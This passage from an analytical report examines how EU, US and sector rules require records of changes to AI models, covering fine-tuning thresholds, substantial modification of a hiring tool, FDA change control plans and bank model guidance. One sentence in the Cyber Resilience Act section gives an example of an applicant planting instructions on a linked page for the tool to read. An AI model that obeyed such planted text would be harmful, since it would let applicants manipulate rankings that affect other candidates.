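Below the threshold, the company needs no technical documentation of the model, no information for downstream providers, no copyright policy under the Act and no public summary. CMS advises such companies to record how they integrated the model and why their changes do not make them a model provider. For the applicant-ranking company, this could be half a page giving the name and version of the base model, the number of tokens and passes, and a comparison of its compute with the threshold. The duties for high-risk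 systems will require the company to keep other records about its tool.

If the company trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, copyright law would still apply to the copying, but the company would not have to publish a summary of where the text came from. A novelist checking whether her books were in the training data could consult the original developer's summary, but it would not cover the added text.

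### When nobody has to update the documentation

After a small fine-tune, a model can circulate without accurate documentation, and no one may be obliged to write any. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations and publishes the new weights, and a software firm builds a product on them. The firm is entitled to information from the model's provider, but the provider is still the original developer, whose information describes the original model. The company that fine-tuned it has no obligation to the firm under Article 53.

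Orrick suggests that the duty falls on the original developer by implication. If so, the developer may be unable to fulfil it, because the Act does not require modifiers to report what they did. The developer of a popular open-weight model would have to track everyone who downloads and retrains it. The Code's commitment more naturally covers only the signatory's own versions, and on that reading nobody is responsible for the others.

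The documentation gap grows with each modification. If every modification in a family like Granite's is small, none of the later developers has to keep a file. Someone using a fifth-generation model would have whatever documentation IBM provides, plus four generations of model descriptions that developers could fill in or leave blank.

The European Commission argues in its FAQ that not every modification should count as creating a new model. It presents the high threshold as a deliberate balance that lets the "vast majority" of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden, and adds that even significant modifications require only the limited file.

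This is a reasonable argument against making every modifier a provider. Provider status brings a copyright policy, a public summary, possibly an EU representative, and exposure to large fines, and few hobbyists could manage all that. The form is also long, with descriptive fields whose recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words. But the Commission has given no reason to exempt small modifiers from recording the base model's name, the data, the method and the amount of training. These would fit on a page, and a developer who has just finished a training run knows all four. Requiring that page would probably take a change to the Act, since Article 53 applies only to providers.

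### Open-source models

Even companies that count as providers are exempt from much of this record-keeping if their model is free and open-source. Points (a) and (b) of Article 53 do not apply to them, and developers from outside the EU need no representative. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights, the architecture and usage information already makes a model transparent, but does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it complied with copyright law. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

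To meet the conditions, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if it is available only on the developer's own platform and users there pay or see advertisements. Developers may restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

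The exemption removes the form's dependencies field, which is relevant to lineage, along with the compute figure and the description of training. That leaves the public summary as the main place where an open model's parentage could be disclosed under the Act. Orrick reports that the summary template, like the form, calls for information about modified or fine-tuned models. A missing or careless summary is therefore a more serious problem for an open model than for a closed one.

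The Commission accepts open licences that require people to credit the original developer when they distribute the model or a derivative of it. Anyone who complies with such a term creates a basic lineage record, however small their modification. That record will usually contain a name and a copyright notice, but nothing about what the modifier did.

The exemption can also leave a closed model without documentation of its parent. The Commission allows a modifier to redistribute its version of an open model under proprietary terms. If the modification exceeds the threshold, the modifier must document its own changes, but the parent's developer may never have had to write technical documentation. The AI Office could then have a complete file on the modification but have to reconstruct the parent's training from published material and whatever it can learn by asking.

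### Supervision since August 2026

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now evaluate models, request documents and information, and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute says the corrective measures can include withdrawing or recalling a model.

For modified models, the AI Office's power to evaluate may be more useful than its power to request documents. With access to the parent and the modified version, the office could test both to see how much the model changed, instead of relying on the compute ratio. It would still need a lineage record to know which parent to test.

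Stan notes that refusing to answer a request for information is enough for a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes an intermediate step, in which the Commission repeats an unanswered request before penalising the company.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". He says the office expected companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as carrying systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. In *AI companies get information requests from EU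 on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the contents to Euractiv. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. These developers had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Some providers received no questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

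None of these accounts mentions base models, fine-tuning or modification history. The AI Office may still have covered the subject, because a request for a provider's technical documentation could include the dependencies field without anyone remarking on it. The questions about missing summaries come closest to the subject, since the template covers modified models. But the summer's safety incidents evidently set the priorities, and still did in November, when the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

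The requests also depend on the AI Office knowing whom to ask. A company that wrongly believes its modification is below the threshold will publish no summary and send no notification, so the AI Office cannot tell it apart from the many companies that are right unless someone else reports it.

The European Commission has opened three channels for reporting alleged infringements of the AI Act. The first is for downstream providers, who have a right to complain under Article 89. The Commission requires them to explain why they qualify as downstream providers and to give enough detail to assess the alleged infringement, with supporting documents where possible. The second, the Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool*, is open to everyone but excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. The third is for whistleblowers with a professional connection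 to a provider, and PPC Land reports that it is the only one that accepts anonymous reports.

A software firm that builds on an undocumented model can use the first channel, but only against a *provider*. If the model is a small fine-tune, the firm would have to complain about the original developer, whose documentation may be accurate for the model it released. An employee who knows that a company has understated its training compute can use the whistleblower tool. An outsider who works out a model's real parentage from network traffic, as happened with Composer 2, can use none of the three channels unless they also build on the model or work with its maker. They could alert a national authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers.

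## Change records for high-risk AI systems in the EU

The company that sells the applicant-ranking tool has almost nothing to document about its model, because its training run was far below the one-third threshold. But it must keep a long file on its *system*, because ranking job applicants is a high-risk use regardless of how much training went into the tool.

A company can take on these duties without training anything. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses a prepared prompt to turn a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. The company in the running example downloaded a model, not a finished system.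 It has the same duties because it developed the tool and sells it, which makes it the provider.

The purpose is less clear when a firm gives every employee a general assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees while still ranking people by hand. CERRE leaves open whether this makes the firm a provider, and warns that a low threshold would make providers of many ordinary users. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, suggest that the firm should not rely on the human ranking as a defence, because human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments. A provider can classify a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant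 risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but must write down that assessment before the system goes on the market.

### When a change creates a new system

Once a high-risk system is on the market, the provider must determine whether each change is a "substantial modification". Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. Recital 128 treats a substantially modified system as a new one, and Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for it, even if the system stays with its current user.

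CERRE applies this to a retailer that buys a tool much like the one in the running example. The seller assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that analyses candidates' videos. The seller did not plan for these changes or validate the model on such data. Promotion is also a separate entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses. CERRE considers a substantial modification likely, and the retailer would become the provider because it made the change.

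Whether a change was "planned" depends on what the provider wrote before the first sale. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic, so the exception may not cover a company whose engineers retrain a model every quarter. Such a company can probably rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes foreseen changes to any kind of system, but it must still assess the change and not just mention it. *Annex IV* calls for a detailed description of predetermined changes, the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and test reports that cover those changes. A sentence reserving the right to "retrain on new data" would meet none of these requirements.

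CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad one costs more but lets the provider and its customers make later changes without repeating it, while a narrow one shifts the cost to whoever first needs a change.

The word "affected" is harder to interpret. A narrow reading would cover only changes after which the system no longer meets the requirements. But nobody may sell such a system anyway, so a new assessment would serve little purpose. A more sensible test is whether the evidence from the old assessment still holds for the changed system. Recital 128 goes further and refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Applied literally, this would mean treating a system as new after much routine maintenance.

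The Commission's Blue Guide is more lenient. It counts changes that create a new kind of hazard or raise the level of risk, and treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. CERRE would count new functions that bring new or heightened risks, and changes that *significantly* affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the CERRE series, and a higher threshold would suit them. But without one, it would probably be very hard for anyone to run a regularly updated product.

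Changes of intended purpose can also be hard to classify. In one of CERRE's variants, the retailer leaves the tool untouched but starts using it for all its vacancies, including head-office jobs. CERRE thinks a move from one listed high-risk use to another is presumably a substantial modification, but finds expansion within a single listed use ambiguous. A substantial modification must also be a change to the system, and here the software is identical, so the retailer may be misusing the tool rather than modifying it. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The seller should therefore state which jobs it tested the tool for, because there is nothing else to compare the retailer's use with.

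### Who takes over the file

If the seller made the substantial modification, it assesses the system again. For the job-applicant tool, this is a self-assessment. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains that providers of employment systems use internal control, while some biometric systems need assessment by an independent notified body. A notified body can examine the training data and, as a last resort, the trained model and its parameters. For employment systems, nobody outside the company checks how the provider has classified its changes until an authority asks to see the file. Under the Blue Guide, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

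A customer that makes the modification becomes the provider of the modified system and must do the assessment. The seller is no longer the provider of that system but remains responsible for the unmodified copies its other customers use. A customer that only puts its own name on a high-risk system also becomes a provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.

The new provider needs the seller's records, and the Act gives it more help in getting them than it gives people who modify general-purpose models. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that the original provider's duty to cooperate includes supplying technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The EU's amending regulation also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A seller can avoid the duty by clearly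 specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but this would be of little use to the seller of the ranking tool, whose system was high-risk from the start.

CERRE finds that customers have no direct duty to tell the seller about a modification. The seller may therefore first learn of it when the customer asks for documents, or when a regulator mistakenly contacts the seller instead of the customer.

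### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Unlike the annexes for general-purpose models, it includes an item for other companies' pre-trained components, which is the obvious place to record the base model.

| Annex IV item | What the provider records | The applicant-ranking tool |
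|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Version, and its relation to previous versions | Version 1.1, retrained from 1.0 |
| 2(a) | Third parties' pre-trained systems or tools, and how the provider used or modified them | The 70-billion-parameter model, in the version downloaded, and how the company fine-tuned it |
| 2(c) | Computational resources for development, training and testing | 1.26 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the fine-tuning run, plus testing |
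| 2(d) | Provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | 100 million tokens, and whose hiring decisions supplied the labels |
| 2(f) | Predetermined changes, and how the system stays compliant | Quarterly retraining on recent applications, within stated limits |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, with dated and signed reports | Accuracy and shortlisting rates for different groups |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the lifecycle | Each retraining, new setting or replacement of the model |

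The documentation required by Annex IV is close to a lineage record, but it does not specifically have to include a fingerprint of the base model or a record of its ancestors. Item 6 covers only "relevant" changes "made by the provider". The seller's file therefore need not include what the retailer did, and the provider decides which changes are relevant. A cautious provider would record every change and explain why it treated any as minor, since an authority may later want to know what the company considered at the time.

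CERRE suggests that guidance should sort changes by whether they affect the model (fine-tuning on different data, distillation or unlearning), the surrounding system (new tools, data sources or system prompts), the safeguards (filters and safety thresholds) or the organisation (who oversees the system and who monitors it after sale). A lineage record covers only the model. It would stay the same if a company replaced a careful recruiter with one who approves every shortlist without reading it, even though the human oversight described in the file would no longer exist.

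Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the companies using the systems to keep the event logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

### Operating logs and training histories

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or that may result in a substantial modification. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, says current logs typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these records are insufficient for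 work shared by people and AI systems, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check something.

An operating log and a training history contain different information. The log might show that on 4 May version 1.1 gave an applicant a score of 71 and that a recruiter rejected her. The training history would show that the company made version 1.1 by retraining version 1.0 on another twelve months of applications, most of them from city-centre shops. An auditor with only the log could see that scores for rural applicants fell in May but not why. If the auditor had only the training history, they could suspect a problem with rural applicants but not establish that it affected anyone.

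The two records are useful together only if they share an identifier. A version number is not precise enough, so the log should contain the fingerprint of the model file. Article 12 concerns how the system functions, so the log doesn't have to include a training run in the company's data centre, but it should record when the tool starts using new weights.

A company that keeps logs for only six months cannot use them to detect slow changes in the tool's behaviour since it was first assessed. Keeping all the logs for ten years is not a good solution, because they contain applicants' personal data and data protection law limits how long a company may hold it. Monthly statistics for each model version would help, such as the number of applicants and the share shortlisted in each group. If the groups are large enough, these figures identify nobody, and the company can keep them with the technical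 file.

### Retraining, new scoring weights and a new model

CERRE's other variants of the retailer case involve routine changes. In one, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool's performance may shift slightly for some demographic groups.

If the seller described this retraining in its conformity assessment, tested it and set limits, a retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. The limits need some care because small changes can add up. Suppose the tool initially shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 29 per cent of female ones, and the plan allows each retraining to widen the gap by up to one percentage point over the *previous* version. After six retrainings the gap could be seven points without any of them breaking the plan's limit. If the plan instead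 applies the one-point limit relative to the version originally assessed, the second such increase already breaks it.

CERRE proposes periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it wants the Commission to weigh this against the extra burden. Such checks seem worthwhile for a hiring tool, because retraining it on applications labelled with recent hiring decisions that it influenced can reinforce an earlier bias. They would also take little work if the company has kept the original version and a fixed set of test applications.

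If the seller did not plan for retraining, the decision depends on whether the original evidence of compliance still applies to the retrained model. If the original tests are run again and accuracy and shortlisting rates hardly change, there is a reasonable case that compliance is unaffected. If the results change a lot, the retailer may become the provider of a high-risk system because it did the retraining, even though its HR department regarded the work as routine upkeep.

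In another variant, the HR department does no training. It uses the seller's settings page to change how much the ranking depends on experience, qualifications or other criteria, and to lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. These "scoring weights" are separate from the model's weights, so the lineage record would stay the same. The changes could still affect who gets an interview. For example, giving more weight to unbroken employment would probably disadvantage people who have taken parental leave.

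CERRE does not decide this case. The seller built the settings page, so it evidently expected customers to change the settings, but it may have tested only the default values. The fairest reading is probably that changes within the range the seller tested are planned changes and others are not. The seller can make this easy to apply by limiting the page to tested values and having the tool log the old setting, the new one, the date and the person who changed it.

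In the last variant, the seller replaces the general-purpose model underneath the tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. The exception for systems that continue to learn fits this case badly, because the new version is a different model. A seller could try to plan for replacements by fixing the tests that any new model must pass. This would probably not be enough, since a model that did not exist when the seller made the plan may fail in ways the tests do not cover. Without a convincing plan, a replacement that significantly affects accuracy should count as a substantial modification, and the seller needs a new conformity assessment.

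In the running example, the upgrade would also start a new lineage. The company's fine-tuning changed the weights of the old 70-billion-parameter model, and the company can't transfer those changes to a model with different weights, so it would have to fine-tune again and test the result. The record should list version 2.0 as a child of the new base model, not of version 1.1, even though customers see one continuous product.

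Some sellers use a model through another company's interface and don't control when that company updates or retires it. Article 25 already required suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and assistance they will provide, and the July 2026 amendment helps a little by expressly including suppliers of AI models. A seller could use the agreement to require notice of every model update. The exemption for free and open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, so the developer of the open-weight model in the running example appears to need an agreement too. It is not clear how the developer could reach one with every company that downloads the weights.

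CERRE also gives a hospital example in which a change affects systems that nobody has modified. One AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and others use its score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the other systems may receive values outside the range their makers validated, even though their own change records would be empty. Annex IV requires each provider to document how its system interacts with other AI systems, which would at least help an investigator identify which systems to examine.

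### The 2026 amendment and older systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device. The postponed rules include the articles on documentation, logging and the allocation of responsibility. The regulation did not postpone Article 43, on conformity assessment, but providers have little to assess until the other requirements apply.

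The amendment left Annex IV, Article 12 and the rule on substantial modification in Article 43 unchanged. Small and medium-sized companies could already submit the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. Companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission has yet to establish, and the amount of lineage information the simplified version includes will depend on that form. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on the plan for monitoring systems after sale, which is part of the technical documentation.

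Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment clarifies that if one unit was sold before that date, this exemption also applies to later units of the same type and model, provided that the design stays the same. Recital 177 of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. If the company started selling its ranking tool in 2026, it could keep selling it in 2028 without a conformity assessment, as long as it made no such change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

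The exception for planned changes depends on an initial conformity assessment, and an older system has none, so every later retraining counts as unplanned. A company that retrains regularly will therefore need good evidence of what the tool was like on 2 December 2027, including the model's fingerprint and a full set of test results, to show that later versions have not changed significantly. It may also be tempted to leave a flawed model alone, because improving it could bring the whole system under the Act.

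The Commission still has to publish guidance on which changes count as substantial modifications. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office was developing guidelines on classification, responsibilities along the value chain and substantial modification. Only the classification guidelines had been published by then, in draft. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product safety law, but none for those on substantial modification. CERRE wants the substantial modification guidelines to list changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on software in medical devices does.

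### Product liability and cybersecurity

A change can also shift legal responsibility for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, without the victim having to prove negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer.

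If a product's safety rules include a test for substantial modification, the Directive uses that test. A company that becomes the new provider of a high-risk AI system will therefore usually become its new manufacturer as well. For products whose safety rules have no such test, the Directive has its own, which resembles the Blue Guide's.

A modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easier to show for a car with a new radio than for a fully fine-tuned model, where every parameter may have changed. The best available evidence may be whether the original base model makes the same mistake on the same input, and testing that requires having kept the exact version. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume the product defective if the defendant refuses. A substantial modification also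 starts a new ten-year period for claims, so a record with the wrong date could affect whether a victim can still bring a claim.

The Directive would rarely matter for the applicant-ranking tool. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job or discrimination as such. A rejected applicant would have to rely on employment and equality law.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its definition of substantial modification mirrors the AI Act's, according to CERRE. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the main obligations start on 11 December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act generally covers software that customers install and the services that software depends on, but not tools used only through a website.

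In its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission considered whether a software update introduces new routes of attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks already identified. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* explains that the final version, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding and includes 67 practical examples. CERRE thinks the AI Act guidelines could borrow the method but not the thresholds, because the high-risk requirements cover more than security.

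The same change can therefore be substantial under one law but not the other. If the company lets its tool open links in applicants' CVs, an applicant could plant instructions on a linked page. This new route of attack might make the update substantial under the Cyber Resilience Act even if the rankings stay the same. Retraining that lowers older applicants' scores could be substantial under the AI Act without affecting security. Under the July amendment, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the company still has to assess each change under both laws.

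## Change records in medicine, banking and vehicles

Regulators of medical devices, banks and vehicles dealt with modified products before the AI Act, and each sector keeps a different kind of record. The US device regulator can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Bank supervisors mostly leave each bank to control changes to its own models and review the results during examinations. Vehicle authorities rely on an identification number that the manufacturer must change when an update affects the vehicle's approval.

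### When a changed device needs a new submission

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. It must submit another 510(k) before selling a version with a major change in intended use, or with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks this test into four questions:

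1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or call for a new or altered safeguard against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use?

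A yes to question 1 or 2 usually means no new submission is necessary, and a yes to question 3 or 4 means one probably is. For a retrained model, the answer often depends on question 4. Improvements count too, so a manufacturer that retrains a model to detect far more tumours probably has to submit the new version. Good test results do not remove the duty to submit if the manufacturer's risk assessment has already found that the change could have a significant effect.

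The manufacturer answers these questions itself. If it concludes that no submission is necessary, it writes down its analysis and keeps it on file in a memo known in the industry as a "letter to file". It must also document the change in its quality system and show the records to an FDA investigator on request. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485, which likewise requires manufacturers to review design changes and keep records of them.

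Each memo has to compare the new version with the most recently cleared version, not with last month's. When several small changes together cross the threshold, the manufacturer has to make a new submission. This rule guards against the gradual drift that repeated retraining could cause in the applicant-ranking tool. It works only if the manufacturer has kept the cleared version and can still run it.

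A new 510(k) should also describe earlier changes that did not need their own submission, if they concern matters covered in the original 510(k). The FDA may therefore first read about such a change years later, when another change requires a new submission. A companion document, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, covers labelling, materials and other non-software changes, and has an appendix on documentation.

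### The predetermined change control plan

Under these rules alone, a manufacturer that retrains a model every quarter might need a new submission each time. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express power to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain for AI devices, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps them.

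The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make and the performance each should reach. The FDA wants the number of changes to be limited. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether all devices will receive the same version. If each hospital's device adapts to local patients, one cleared product can become dozens of slightly different models.

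The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. It should also explain how all the data used to train, tune and test the first version relate to the data used for every later version, which is close to a lineage record for data. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent modified version. The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how testing will control the risks.

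The FDA authorises the plan as part of the device, and its letter names the plan's title and version number. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol and documents each change. If it departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency can seek its seizure or an injunction. Most changes to the plan itself need FDA review first. The EU AI Act's rules on predetermined changes use a similar idea, but no outside body reviews a hiring tool's plan before sale.

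The FDA's guidance illustrates the process with an imaginary intensive care monitor. The device reads heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a set margin of the original device's.

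The guidance leaves the figures blank. Suppose the cleared version detects 95 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points, which sets the limit at 93 per cent. A retrained version detects 94.6 per cent in a test on about 1,400 emergencies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 93.4 to 95.8. The whole interval is above the limit, so if false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update. It documents the change, revises the label and informs the hospitals. If the same 94.6 per cent came from a test on about 300 emergencies, the interval would start near 92 per cent and the update would fail.

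In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the earlier version could not do, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan did not cover prediction or specify how to test it. Whether the same weights fall within the plan could therefore depend on whether the device is marketed as an alarm or as a predictor. The lineage record would be identical in both cases, since only the manufacturer's claims about the device differ.

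Another of the agency's examples concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrained it for a group of patients named in the plan, but had to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol, so the FDA would require a new submission. To detect such a case, an inspector needs a record of what the manufacturer did as well as what it planned.

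### Retraining until something passes

A retrained version that fails its tests should not go on sale, and the FDA recommends that manufacturers record the failure. But a manufacturer can train again with a different random seed, which determines the order of the data and other chance elements. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) shows how much the seed can matter. The researchers fine-tuned models to detect false answers, running each of 36 combinations of model and amount of data 59 times. In one combination, 12 of the 59 runs fell below the required score, and several of those were close to guessing.

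The released model's lineage record might include only the run that passed, which is a problem if the manufacturer keeps testing on the same data. Suppose an inadequate model has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains and tests twenty such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

Choi and colleagues propose recording how many runs the developer made, including discarded ones, and how many missed the required score. Twenty-two runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 10 per cent. Neither the FDA nor the AI Act explicitly calls for such a figure. Producing it would take little compute for small models, and Choi and colleagues' largest, with 14 billion parameters, needed about 2.6 hours for 59 runs. For a device trained over several weeks, the runs could take more time and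 compute than the update justifies. They also concede that no outsider can confirm that a developer has counted every run.

### How the FDA learns of a change

The FDA can learn of a change from a later submission, an inspection, a report of patient harm, a complaint or advertising. In May 2023, after an inspection in 2022, the agency sent a warning letter to iRhythm Technologies, which makes wearable heart monitors and software that detects irregular rhythms. The agency objected that the company was promoting its Zio AT monitor for near-real-time monitoring of high-risk patients, a use that the FDA had not cleared and considered a major change.

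That case concerned a new use, which the company's marketing revealed. An unannounced retraining leaves no such public evidence. To challenge it, an FDA investigator would have to request the change records, find the relevant memo and disagree with its reasoning.

Public summaries of authorised devices should describe any change control plan, including the planned modifications and test methods, so outsiders can find out which devices have one. The labelling should then describe the manufacturer's updates and the data it used. But the manufacturer need not notify the FDA of each update under the plan. It summarises them only in its next required submission, and outsiders cannot count its letters to file.

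A competitor that wants to show that its new product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. A retrained version becomes a valid comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### Older devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced earlier directives in 2021, but manufacturers can sell many devices with certificates under the old law until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. They lose this option for a device if they significantly change its design or intended purpose. MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the committee of national device authorities, helps them decide whether a change is significant.

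Its software chart treats a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic or therapeutic function as significant, but ordinarily not error fixes, security patches or changes to the look of the screen. Retraining is hard to classify this way because it can alter a diagnosis without changing the program code. The cautious reading is that new weights that change clinical results amount to a changed algorithm, and that a company relying on the opposite view should have test results to support it.

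The manufacturer first assesses the change and documents its assessment. The notified body, the private certifier that audits the manufacturer, can examine that assessment during its regular surveillance. If the change is significant, the manufacturer needs a certificate under the new regulation before selling the changed version. As with older high-risk systems under the AI Act, a company may therefore put off an improvement to avoid a full assessment.

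### Bank models and the end of SR 11-7

Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will default, detect fraud and measure losses from trading. Supervisors expect a bank to keep an inventory of its models, document them, and have competent people independent of the developers examine them. Supervisors rarely approve the models one by one.

For fifteen years, the main US text on model risk in banking was a 2011 letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with considerably looser guidance, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under SR 11-7, banks were to maintain a comprehensive inventory of models, validate material changes and review every model at least once a year. The new text, the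 Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes an inventory as common industry practice and lets the timing of validation depend on a model's purpose, the extent of its changes and other practical matters.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. Failing to keep a log of model versions is therefore not in itself a breach of the guidance, but it leaves a bank in a weaker position when something goes wrong.

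The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as new and rapidly changing, but it covers other AI. A bank that retrains a conventional fraud classifier should therefore consider the guidance, while a bank that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter language model to draft credit reports would turn to its general risk controls. The guidance does not define generative AI, so it is unclear whether a language model fine-tuned to give only a probability of default is covered. I would treat it as covered, since the bank uses it exactly like a traditional credit model.

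Supervisors are still considering the excluded models. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Later that year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. It has separate parts on extending model risk management, on vendors, and on documentation and auditability.

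Examinations are a supervisor's main way to discover an undocumented change. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received a common set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. An examiner can ask for a bank's model inventory and follow one model through its change log, but will miss models the bank has not listed unless staff or other documents mention them.

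### Britain and Canada

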